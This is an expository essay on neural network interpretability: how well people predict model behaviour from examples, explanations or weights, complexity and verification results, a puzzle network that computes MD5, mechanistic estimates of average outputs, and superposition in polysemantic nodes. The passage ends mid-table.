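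In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well students could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Thirty-two students, all with at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions. In one test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version. The test inputs included as many of the network's errors as its successes, so students could not succeed by giving the correct answer themselves. In the second test, half of the alterations changed the output, so guessing would also have scored 50 percent.

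After seeing 16 examples without explanations, the students correctly predicted 70 percent of the network's outputs for new inputs and 63 percent for altered ones. The examples had given them some sense of how the network behaved. Hase and Bansal then added explanations from five methods and tested the students again. One method, LIME, fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs near one input and lists the words or entries that matter most in that sum. It raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. A method that shows the student a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by between 9 and 10 points. No other change was clearly larger than chance would produce. With twenty such comparisons, about one would look significant by luck, so even these two results are tentative. The students also rated how well each explanation showed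 the network's reasons, but their ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations would help them predict.

In one failed case, the network had rated a film review positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. The network switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The explanation had given no information about how the network would rate the review without "bittersweet". Explanations in pictures seem to have had similar trouble. According to the overview in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it.

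### From one answer of a language model to another

Users can ask a language model almost anything, so they have to judge from a few answers how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law and logic puzzles.

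For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether the model would get the other right. People seemed to revise their opinion more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. They generalised regularly enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict when they would do it. But their expectations were sometimes badly wrong. In one puzzle, three people on a football team swap positions. Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out where Claire ended up, and participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle about Alice, which it got wrong. It also solved a problem about income and saving, then failed at plain arithmetic with single-digit numbers.

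Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual successes and failures. When missed opportunities and mistakes counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When mistakes counted 99 times as much, which suits a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, it had the worst, 0.379, slightly below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much smaller model. A capable model may give so many good answers that people also trust it where it fails. But the gaps between models are small when mistakes count more, and the scores depend on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. The models are also several generations old.

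### Does it help if the model explains itself?

A chatbot can explain each answer it gives, and a good explanation should let people predict its answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this by having people read a chatbot's answer and explanation, then infer how it would answer related questions. An explanation is useful if it lets people draw many such inferences and those inferences are correct.

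Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 28 volunteers. They took 50 yes/no questions, in the style of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and altered each in seven ways. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original and predicted its answer to the altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. They predicted correctly in the following percentages of cases:

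| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "All" becomes "some", or similar | 82 | 84 |
| Background facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| New version by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| New version by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| New version by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| All changes | 61.4 | 63.4 |

With the explanations, participants made 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Hong and Roth write in their summary that explanations "consistently improve" predictions, which is too strong for these results, since the explanations brought no gain for two of the seven kinds of change. But they also call the gains for human participants modest and uneven, and warn that the sample is small.

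The participants did well when the new question stayed close to the old one, where many of them expected the same answer again. They did worst when the new question reversed an assumption, for example by asking about a country's president after establishing that the country has no king. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time on these questions. Expecting the same answer may have misled people here, and the explanations often did not mention the condition that had changed. Sometimes an explanation led a participant away from a correct guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

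Other language models benefited much more from the same kind of explanation. A weaker model that predicted the answers of GPT-4 and other models gained about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one gained about 15. But on the questions that people had also judged, the predicting model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations do help to predict a model's behaviour, but it also uses language models as predictors. Comparing their accuracy with and without the explanations can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people manage to use it.

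### Predicting from the weights

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict from weights, which none of these studies of language models did, though they used much smaller models. They first tested simulatability, which is whether a person can step through a model in reasonable time and get its output. Using an online form, 1,000 participants worked through every multiplication and addition to reach a yes-or-no answer. The researchers then changed one input and asked for the new answer. Participants could still see their earlier working, but the form had no fields for a second calculation.

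Each person worked with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple comparisons, with a logistic regression, which is one weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, and with a small ReLU network. Slack and colleagues counted the 930 people who had passed an attention check and said they had tried. Of these, the following numbers answered correctly:

| Model | Original input | After one input changed | Both |
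|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 | 719 | 594 |
| Logistic regression | 592 | 579 | 425 |
| ReLU network | 556 | 499 | 337 |

Guessing would give about 465 correct answers in either task. The difference between that and the 499 correct answers for the network could be luck, once we correct for the 28 statistical tests the researchers considered. Without that correction, the difference would be weak evidence of skill.

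One network on the form, for example, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each and one output node, for 25 parameters in all. (A note on the software mentions only one hidden layer.) With the inputs −85 and −17, the first hidden layer outputs 206.54, 16.42 and 0. All three sums in the second hidden layer are negative, so its nodes all output 0. That leaves only the output node's bias, −4.78, which the sigmoid turns into a number near 0, meaning "no".

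Now the first input changes to −89. The two active nodes rise to 216.22 and 17.26, but every weight leading from them to the second layer is negative or zero. The sums there can only fall or stay the same, so the second layer remains off and the answer is again "no". A person who notices the signs can predict this without doing any new multiplication. The network stays in the same linear region, as described earlier.

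The 374 participants who got the first answer wrong never got far enough to reason like this. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on the network, although calculating its output takes fewer than 30 multiplications. Of the 556 who got the first answer right, 337 (61 percent) also predicted the second correctly, compared with 72 percent for the logistic regression and 83 percent for the decision tree. Calculating the first answer correctly therefore seems to have helped people predict the network's next output, but less than it helped with the other models. The participants were members of the public who had at least finished high school, and specialists might do better.

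Reading a language model's activations requires a program. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool for people who write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. To get a direction for empathy, for example, they recorded a small Llama model's activations during empathetic and cold replies, then subtracted the cold average from the empathetic one. The tool measures how far the activations for a user's instructions lie along this direction. According to the tool's scores, users in an online study misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Because this comparison uses those scores rather than the chatbots' later conversations, it doesn't show whether the tool or the users predicted the behaviour better.

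### Is familiarity enough?

Some evidence suggests that users need only experience with a network to predict its output, just as most drivers know what their car will do without being able to explain its engine. The volunteers in Vienna correctly predicted about four out of five answers when the new question was close to the old one. People can also learn where a model tends to fail. An earlier research group had taught people about GPT-3.5's typical errors, but this did not improve their results when they used it to answer test questions. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that a person may rightly distrust an answer and still be unable to find the correct one. When they measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, teaching did help.

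Such teaching requires a pattern in the errors, however. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. Leaving out one type with no right answers, they found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2 percent. If this holds for other models, errors become rarer and more scattered as models improve, which makes them harder to learn from experience. Users would also have to learn the patterns again for each new model.

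Experience did not help people in the cases where a warning would have been most useful. The football puzzle looked like the one before it, the flat with three bathrooms came after ten ordinary ones, and the reversed assumptions led to predictions worse than chance. Familiarity is probably enough for someone who asks everyday questions and can tolerate a wrong answer, but not for someone who has to know beforehand which unusual input will cause a mistake.

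Seeing the weights might not have warned them. Participants shown every weight of a tiny network did little better than guessing, and people shown the eight weights of a model that priced flats did worse than people shown none. In these experiments, seeing the weights helped only when there were two.

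## Is there a quicker way to know what a network does than running it?

People in these experiments learned little from the weights, but a computer program can read millions of them and might find a shortcut that people miss. Whether a shortcut exists depends on whether we want the output for a particular input, a guarantee about every possible input, or an average over inputs.

### One input

A forward pass takes about one multiplication per weight, and an exact method can rarely use fewer for a single input. Suppose a program computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b without reading w₃. Raising w₃ by 1 changes the correct sum by x₃ but doesn't change the program's answer, so unless x₃ is 0, the program must be wrong for at least one of the two networks. An exact program can therefore skip only weights that multiply a zero, such as the 0.2 in the cat network, which multiplies the output of a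 node that ReLU had set to 0.

A program could also analyze the network once, before any input arrives, and produce a faster way to calculate its output. This worked for layers without ReLU, where 7,840 weights replaced 12,960, and for the tent network with its even-or-odd rule. Both savings came from a pattern in the network. In a network whose weights follow no pattern, changing almost any weight changes the output for some input, so whatever the program produces must hold nearly as much information as the weights. A table listing the output for every possible input would avoid the arithmetic altogether. The table for XOR has four rows, but for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels the number of rows has 237 digits.

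### Every input at once

Someone deciding whether to approve a network for use in an aircraft wants to know whether it will ever give a particular wrong answer. Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes infeasible, because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty such inputs allow about a million combinations, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

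Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check this quickly. The question "Is there an input for which this network outputs 1?" is in NP, because such an input proves the answer is "yes" and can be checked with one forward pass. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a proof that a program can check this quickly. The question "Does this network output 1 for every input?" is in coNP, because a single input with the output 0 proves the answer is "no".

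A problem in a class is complete for that class if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that the complete problems of NP and coNP have no fast method, though nobody has proved it. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP. Its problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every response, as when a chess player looks for a move that wins whatever the opponent replies. Even checking that a given choice works is a coNP problem.

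Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used these classes to compare models in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They imagined a journal that lets a model reject papers. An author might learn that the model rejected her paper because it had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that changing anything else in the paper would have made no difference. The researchers called this a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input values that fixes the model's answer whatever the other values are.

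For a perceptron, which is a network with no hidden layer, checking a sufficient reason is easy. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Even-if Explanations*, give the example of a hiring model that calculates

−2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃ + 1

and hires anyone whose result is zero or more. Here x₁ is 1 for a part-time job, x₂ is 1 if the applicant asks for less than 5,000 dollars a month, and x₃ is 1 for work on site. An applicant who wants a full-time job on site for less than 5,000 dollars gets 3, so the model hires him. To find out whether "full-time" alone was enough, we give the other inputs the values that hurt him most. With x₂ = 0 the result is 1, and the model still hires him. One calculation has covered all four combinations of the other two inputs, because the worst value of each input in a weighted sum doesn't depend on the rest.

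This shortcut doesn't work with hidden layers, because the effect of one input then depends on which nodes the other inputs have switched on. The proof by Barceló and colleagues uses ReLU nodes to imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) is NOT, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the node h₂ of the XOR network, is AND. These two gates are enough to build any logical formula, so a network can encode any puzzle that can be written as one.

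One such puzzle is whether ten cameras, placed at junctions, can watch every road in a town. We can build a network with one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 if it doesn't. The network outputs 1 if every road has a camera at one end or the other, so with no cameras the output is 0. Ten cameras are enough exactly when we can change that output by changing at most ten inputs. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A program that could quickly find the smallest input change that alters any network's output would therefore also solve the camera problem quickly.

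The full results of Barceló and colleagues look like this:

| Question about a model | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these input values fix the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some k values, or fewer, fix the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

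(#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and experts think it is harder still.) In every row of the table, the network is at least as hard as the other two models, which fits the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret. But finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the flowchart that people in the earlier experiment predicted best. Perceptrons and networks have the same entry for counting, but a program can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron and, on the usual assumptions, cannot do so for a network.

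Most of these problems are hard even for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones, using a finer measure of difficulty and limiting the number of digits in each weight. They found that, if a standard conjecture holds, finding a small change that alters the answer is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that an explanation covering every case can be easier to find than an explanation of one answer. They looked for the smallest set of inputs that a person needs to know to tell the answer in every case. In the hiring model, this set contains the type of contract and the salary but not the place of work. For networks and decision trees, finding this set is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason for one answer, but for perceptrons it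 is harder. An input belongs to the set exactly if changing it alone alters the answer in at least one case, so a program can check each input separately, whereas for one answer it has to search through combinations of inputs.

Searching for circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, is similarly hard. The 32 hidden nodes of the digit network form 4.3 billion possible subsets, and comparing even one of them with the full network on every input can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem. The simplest candidate, a circuit that always answers "no", matches the network only if no input gets a "yes". Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automating it with provable guarantees.

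All these theorems concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, no program is fast on every network, but the theorems don't establish how hard any particular trained network is. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

### What verification programs can prove

In verification, a program proves that a network has some property for all inputs in a given range, or finds a counterexample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks even when the property is simple, but they also built a program that often solves it.

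Researchers tested Reluplex, a method for verifying neural networks, on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a wrong answer between two tested points.

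If we knew which nodes were on, the network would be a linear formula, and the standard simplex method could quickly find an input that breaks the rule or show that there is none. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. The program, Reluplex, puts off choosing between "on" and "off". It starts with values that may contradict ReLU at some nodes and repairs them one at a time. It treats "on" and "off" as separate cases for a node only after repairing that node five times. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the nodes before the limits it had worked out settled whether the others were on or off.

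In a first comparison, Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple questions, and the best solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. It then proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead within a specified range of situations. Checking another rule, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours and 1.5 million separate cases for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the remaining four. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error. The worst case of 2³⁰⁰ did not occur, but the checks could still be slow. Katz and colleagues say they cannot fully guarantee Reluplex's results because it rounds its numbers, as other software does.

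Newer programs rely mostly on bounds, which the XOR network can illustrate. Let both inputs take any value from 0 to 1. Then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − 2·h₂ must lie between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to be of much use, because they ignore that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases at the point where h₂ switches on. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, then y equals 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which also lies between 0 and 1. Together, the two cases prove that y stays between 0 and 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

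The annual competition for such programs gives an idea of what they can attempt today. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's contest used 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The ACAS Xu networks are still among them, but the programs now get less than two minutes per question on average. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has slightly more parameters than the version of GPT-2 in Anand's spreadsheet. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won by combining bounds with splitting. Vibecheck, which its developers had the AI tool Claude Code write over two months, came second.

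The contest can include a network even if no program can answer the questions about it, and Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. Rounding causes trouble here too, because a program may find an input that narrowly breaks a rule by its own arithmetic, while the organisers' software, which adds in a different order, calculates that the rule holds. This year the organisers accepted such borderline cases if the outputs were off by no more than 0.0001, but didn't count them as evidence against another program's proof.

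Mistral Large 4 has about 7,600 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, but stating the property to verify may be a bigger obstacle for language models than size. A verification program needs the property as a formula, for example that a photograph's label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a given amount. Nobody knows how to write "never gives dangerous medical advice" as a formula about token scores.

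### A network that runs only forwards

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights as a puzzle, along with a story that somebody had found it and didn't know what it was for. Almost every text, including "vegetable dog", produced the output 0. The firm had designed the network so that following slopes back from the output, as in training, would not lead to an input with a different result. It wasn't sure anybody could solve the puzzle.

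A student called Alex heard of it from his roommate, who had given up after two nights. Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have chosen them by hand. He began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. They compare 16 whole numbers, which the rest of the network calculates from the text, with 16 fixed numbers stored in the biases. For a calculated number v and a fixed number x, they compute

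ReLU(v − x + 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x − 1)

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. (Its graph is another tent.) The final node adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. Alex now knew exactly which numbers he needed but not which text would produce them.

Alex tried giving the problem to a solver, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it was on, but the solver didn't finish. He then simplified the network. In about 1,500 layers, 80 percent of the nodes only copied a number, so he could merge them with their neighbours. He also merged nodes that had identical inputs and removed ReLU wherever the sum could never be negative. These steps reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing any output, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he calculated bounds for every node, much as verification programs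 do, and found that many nodes could take only a few values. This let him restate the problem with 200,000 yes-or-no variables for another kind of solver. After a day, that solver had reduced them to 20,000 but could get no further.

Alex made progress when he thought about the puzzle's author instead. A person who wanted to defeat solvers might choose a function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a number of fixed length, are the best-known examples. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT told Alex that common hash functions work in blocks like this. He put texts into the network, calculated several kinds of hash for the same texts with ordinary software, and compared these hashes with the numbers arriving at the second-to-last layer. The numbers matched the output of a hash function called MD5.

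Alex then noticed that the network got the hash wrong for texts of more than 32 characters. Hoping to exploit this, he spent two days matching nodes to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program, and traced the error to the first seven layers. These layers store the length of the text in several slots, each of which should hold a number below 256. A length of 384, for example, should become 128 and 1, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network put the whole 384 into the first slot. Alex worked out how this affected the rest of the calculation and modified MD5 to account for it, but the new version seemed just as hard to reverse. When he reported his findings, Jane Street said the bug was an accident and suggested that he try once more.

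The solution was two English words in lower case with a space between them, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, which make 100 million pairs, but the list was too short. He found the answer with a longer list.

By then Alex understood the network about as well as anyone can understand a program. He knew the algorithm and its bug, could match nodes to variables, and could predict the output for any text without using the network. But knowing what the network does made it no easier to reverse. He could find the right text only by calculating hashes forwards for one pair of words after another, and this worked only because a person had chosen a text that was easy to guess. Finding the input is a typical NP problem, since one forward pass confirms the answer. The theorems above concern invented worst cases, but somebody actually built this hard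 case.

### Averages without samples

If the hashes are evenly spread, about one text in 2¹²⁸ makes the puzzle network output 1. We therefore know its average output almost exactly without running it, but we can't use that average to find which text to enter to get a 1. An average is enough for some purposes, such as when a company wants to know how often a network will fail.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs, but halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, is looking for ways to deduce these averages from the weights instead, and calls the results mechanistic estimates. In May 2026 it reported a success with random networks.

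Suppose the sum at a single node follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, and a formula gives the mean output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.06, and it would take about 340,000 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.001.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to whole networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network in which every node takes inputs from all nodes of the previous layer.) Their program starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how the activations are distributed in each layer in turn. The simplest description consists of the mean of each activation and the covariances, which measure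 how much two activations rise and fall together. This description would be complete if all the distributions were bell curves, but ReLU distorts them. The program can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure the distortion. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. The program then reads off the mean of each output without running the network on any inputs.

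The main test used networks with 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 ReLU nodes, and 256 outputs, with all 327,680 weights drawn at random. Wu and colleagues measured the error of both methods against a very precise average from about 17 billion random inputs. For the same number of calculations, the mean squared error of their best versions was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling. It was about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. They prove that the advantage grows in proportion to the width for a fixed number of layers, though the proof covers smoother activation functions than ReLU.

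The method did especially well with rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that an output counted only if its sum exceeded 3. For an event with a probability of about one in 570,000, the method's typical error was less than 30 percent of the true value. With the same amount of calculation, the network could be run on about 5,700 random inputs, which would usually not produce the event even once.

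These gains are in the number of multiplications and additions, but Wu and colleagues say that other operations take up most of the running time in their present software. They also don't know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks. The most important limitation is that the weights were random. In a wide random network, each sum has many small and largely unrelated terms, which keeps its distribution close to a bell curve. Training coordinates the weights, and such estimates have so far failed even for some tiny trained networks. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suspect this was because the network stopped being random as it learned.

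They nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match any other method of estimating averages if it can use the record of how training produced the weights. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The researchers call the conjecture bold and say the result for random networks is only a small piece of evidence for it.

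### Is running the network the only way to use a theory of it?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result with less effort than going through its steps. His main examples are rows of cells that change colour by a simple rule, but he has also applied the idea to neural networks. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about large networks from engineering practice. Engineers trust a machine when they have a simple theory of it that has passed some tests, because the theory also covers cases they haven't tested. Worden argues that a theory of a large network would be a list of billions of weights, which engineers could use to make predictions only by running the network. He also argues that no deduction from it can establish anything about a whole set of inputs, and he thinks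 no future engineer or superintelligence could change this.

He illustrates the point with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it multiplies 120 pairs of numbers correctly, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. A pocket calculator deserves more trust because we know its method and can prove that it works for any two numbers.

For one input and a network without any pattern, Worden is right, since an exact method has to read nearly all the weights. But his claim about deduction is too strong, because Katz and colleagues proved statements about infinitely many inputs to ordinarily trained networks. His reason, that an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output, does not hold for a ReLU network, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change to the input. Anyone can calculate this multiple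 from the weights, and in the ten-layer tent network it is 1,024. A label or a chosen token can still flip abruptly, but Reluplex could sometimes rule that out too. Around one input to an ACAS Xu network, it proved that changes of up to 0.025 never altered the advice, and found a change of no more than 0.05 that did.

Worden also assumes that the shortest theory of a network is its list of weights. That wasn't true of Jane Street's network, because a short MD5 program computes the same function as its 2 million nodes, apart from the bug. But somebody built that network from a short program, and a trained network may not contain one. Lillicrap and Kording have similar doubts about networks that store many facts about the world. We have to study a trained network to find out whether it has a shorter description, because the number of weights doesn't settle the question. Likewise, the size of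 the multiplication table doesn't show whether a short rule could replace it, but anyone could check each entry against the rule that children learn at school.

The result of Wu and colleagues goes further because it doesn't need a short theory. Random weights have no pattern to discover, so the list of weights is already the shortest description of the network. Their program uses that list to calculate an average with less computation than running the network would take for the same accuracy. At least for wide random networks with few layers, a complete list of the weights is therefore useful for more than running the network. This doesn't refute Wolfram, whose idea concerns the exact outcome of a single run. It also doesn't contradict the complexity results, which rule out only methods that are exact and fast for every network.

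None of this gives today's engineers a guarantee about a large language model. Worden advises putting such a model inside a simpler system that can block its outputs, and proving things about that system instead. This advice makes sense even if his claim of impossibility is wrong, though someone still has to define which outputs to block.

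## Why do the numbers at single nodes not say what they mean?

Verification programs and mechanistic estimates use a network's weights without anyone needing to know what each node does. Someone who wants to explain a network in words would probably start with its nodes. That worked for the XOR network, whose two hidden nodes were easy to describe. It rarely works as well for a trained network, because many different sets of weights compute the same function and a single node often helps represent several unrelated things.

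### Different weights for the same function

The output of the XOR network is y = h₁ − 2·h₂. If we list h₂ before h₁ and move their weights along with them, the weight file changes but the outputs stay the same. The digit network has two hidden layers of 16 nodes, and we can arrange each layer in about 21 trillion orders, so the same network could appear in about 4 × 10²⁶ different files. A node's position within its layer therefore has no meaning. The seventh node in one network may not correspond to the seventh node in another, even if both compute the same function.

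We can also change the weights themselves. ReLU(2z) always equals 2·ReLU(z), so doubling a node's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. For h₂ this gives

h₂′ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

y = h₁ − 1·h₂′

For the input (1, 1), the old node outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of −2, so it contributes −2 to y. The new node outputs 2 and has an outgoing weight of −1, so it also contributes −2, and y is still 0. For the other three inputs, both versions of the node output 0. Any positive factor would work as well as 2, so infinitely many sets of weights compute XOR in this way.

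Here a weight of −2 has the same effect as a weight of −1, because the node's activation is 1 in the first version and 2 in the second. Only the node's contribution to the next sum, and whether the node is on, are the same in both versions. Anyone who wants to rank nodes by importance should therefore compare their contributions, not their weights or activations alone.

In a layer without an activation function, the numbers can differ even more without changing the output. Suppose such a layer stores two facts about a text in two nodes: a is 1 if the text is in French, and b is 1 if it mentions a dog. The layer could instead store a + b and a − b. The next layer could recover a as half the sum of the two numbers and b as half their difference, so every output would stay the same, but each node would now respond to both French and dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,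 2022) makes this argument for the lists of numbers that represent words. Someone could mix the numbers with a random matrix and undo the mixing in the following weights, and the model would behave identically.

ReLU rules out most of these mixtures because it acts on each node separately. For an English text about a dog, it would turn a − b = −1 into 0, and the next layer would wrongly recover ½ for both facts. Asking what a single node means therefore makes more sense in layers with ReLU. But a transformer also keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no operation there singles out individual positions in the list.

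### Nodes that respond to several unrelated things

Some nodes have a clear meaning. Researchers have found nodes in image classifiers that respond to curves, and nodes in older language networks that track quotation marks or brackets. But such nodes seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues.

A network can instead represent something by a pattern across many nodes, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and others were already discussing such distributed representations in 1986. Similarly, a digital clock forms every digit from seven bars. The upper left bar lights up for 0, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so you need to see other bars to tell which digit is shown. Brains seem to use such patterns too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on the prefrontal cortex, a brain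 region involved in planning. The experimenters left out the cells that individually responded to some aspect of a task, and could still read that aspect from the activity of the others.

Researchers call a node that responds to several unrelated things a polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues count a node as polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour for each of these things. Otherwise the node might respond to something without the model using that response.

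*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network small enough to check this in detail. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave it 100 input numbers, most of them zero, and trained it to apply ReLU to each one. The simplest solution uses one hidden node per number, but the network had only 50. After training, each input number used 5 to 7 nodes, and each node served 10 to 12 input numbers. An observer who sees that one node is on can therefore tell only that one of about a dozen inputs is probably active, and needs the other nodes to tell which. To test this, the researchers moved one input's activation pattern to the nodes of another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output became the one for the other input. Because the inputs shared nodes, the outputs rose only about 0.81 times as fast as they should have.

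The nodes became polysemantic only under some training rules. When the loss added up squared errors, as is usual, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When the loss used higher powers, such as the fourth, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 inputs. With higher powers, one large error adds much more to the loss than many small ones, so the loss is lower when the network gets every input slightly wrong.

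In a larger network, nobody knows in advance what the nodes might respond to. People usually look at the inputs that activate a node most and try to see what they have in common. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and others applied this method to random combinations of nodes, which presumably had no special role in the network. They found coherent patterns about as often as for single nodes. A clear pattern in the inputs is therefore weak evidence that a node has a meaning of its own.

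### Three features in two nodes

The best-known explanation for polysemantic nodes is superposition, the storage of more features than there are nodes. We can work through a case with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a layer of two nodes, u and v, that have no activation function. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart, like evenly spaced spokes of a wheel: (1, 0), (−½, 0.866) and (−½, −0.866). (The number 0.866 is half the square root of 3.) The two nodes then compute

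u = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

v = 0.866x₂ − 0.866x₃

The next layer has three nodes, which measure how far the point (u, v) lies along each direction and apply ReLU:

r₁ = ReLU(u)

r₂ = ReLU(−½u + 0.866v)

r₃ = ReLU(−½u − 0.866v)

If the network works perfectly, r₁, r₂ and r₃ equal x₁, x₂ and x₃. For features that are either 0 or 1, the results are:

| Active features | u | v | Sums before ReLU | After ReLU |
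|---|---|---|---|---|
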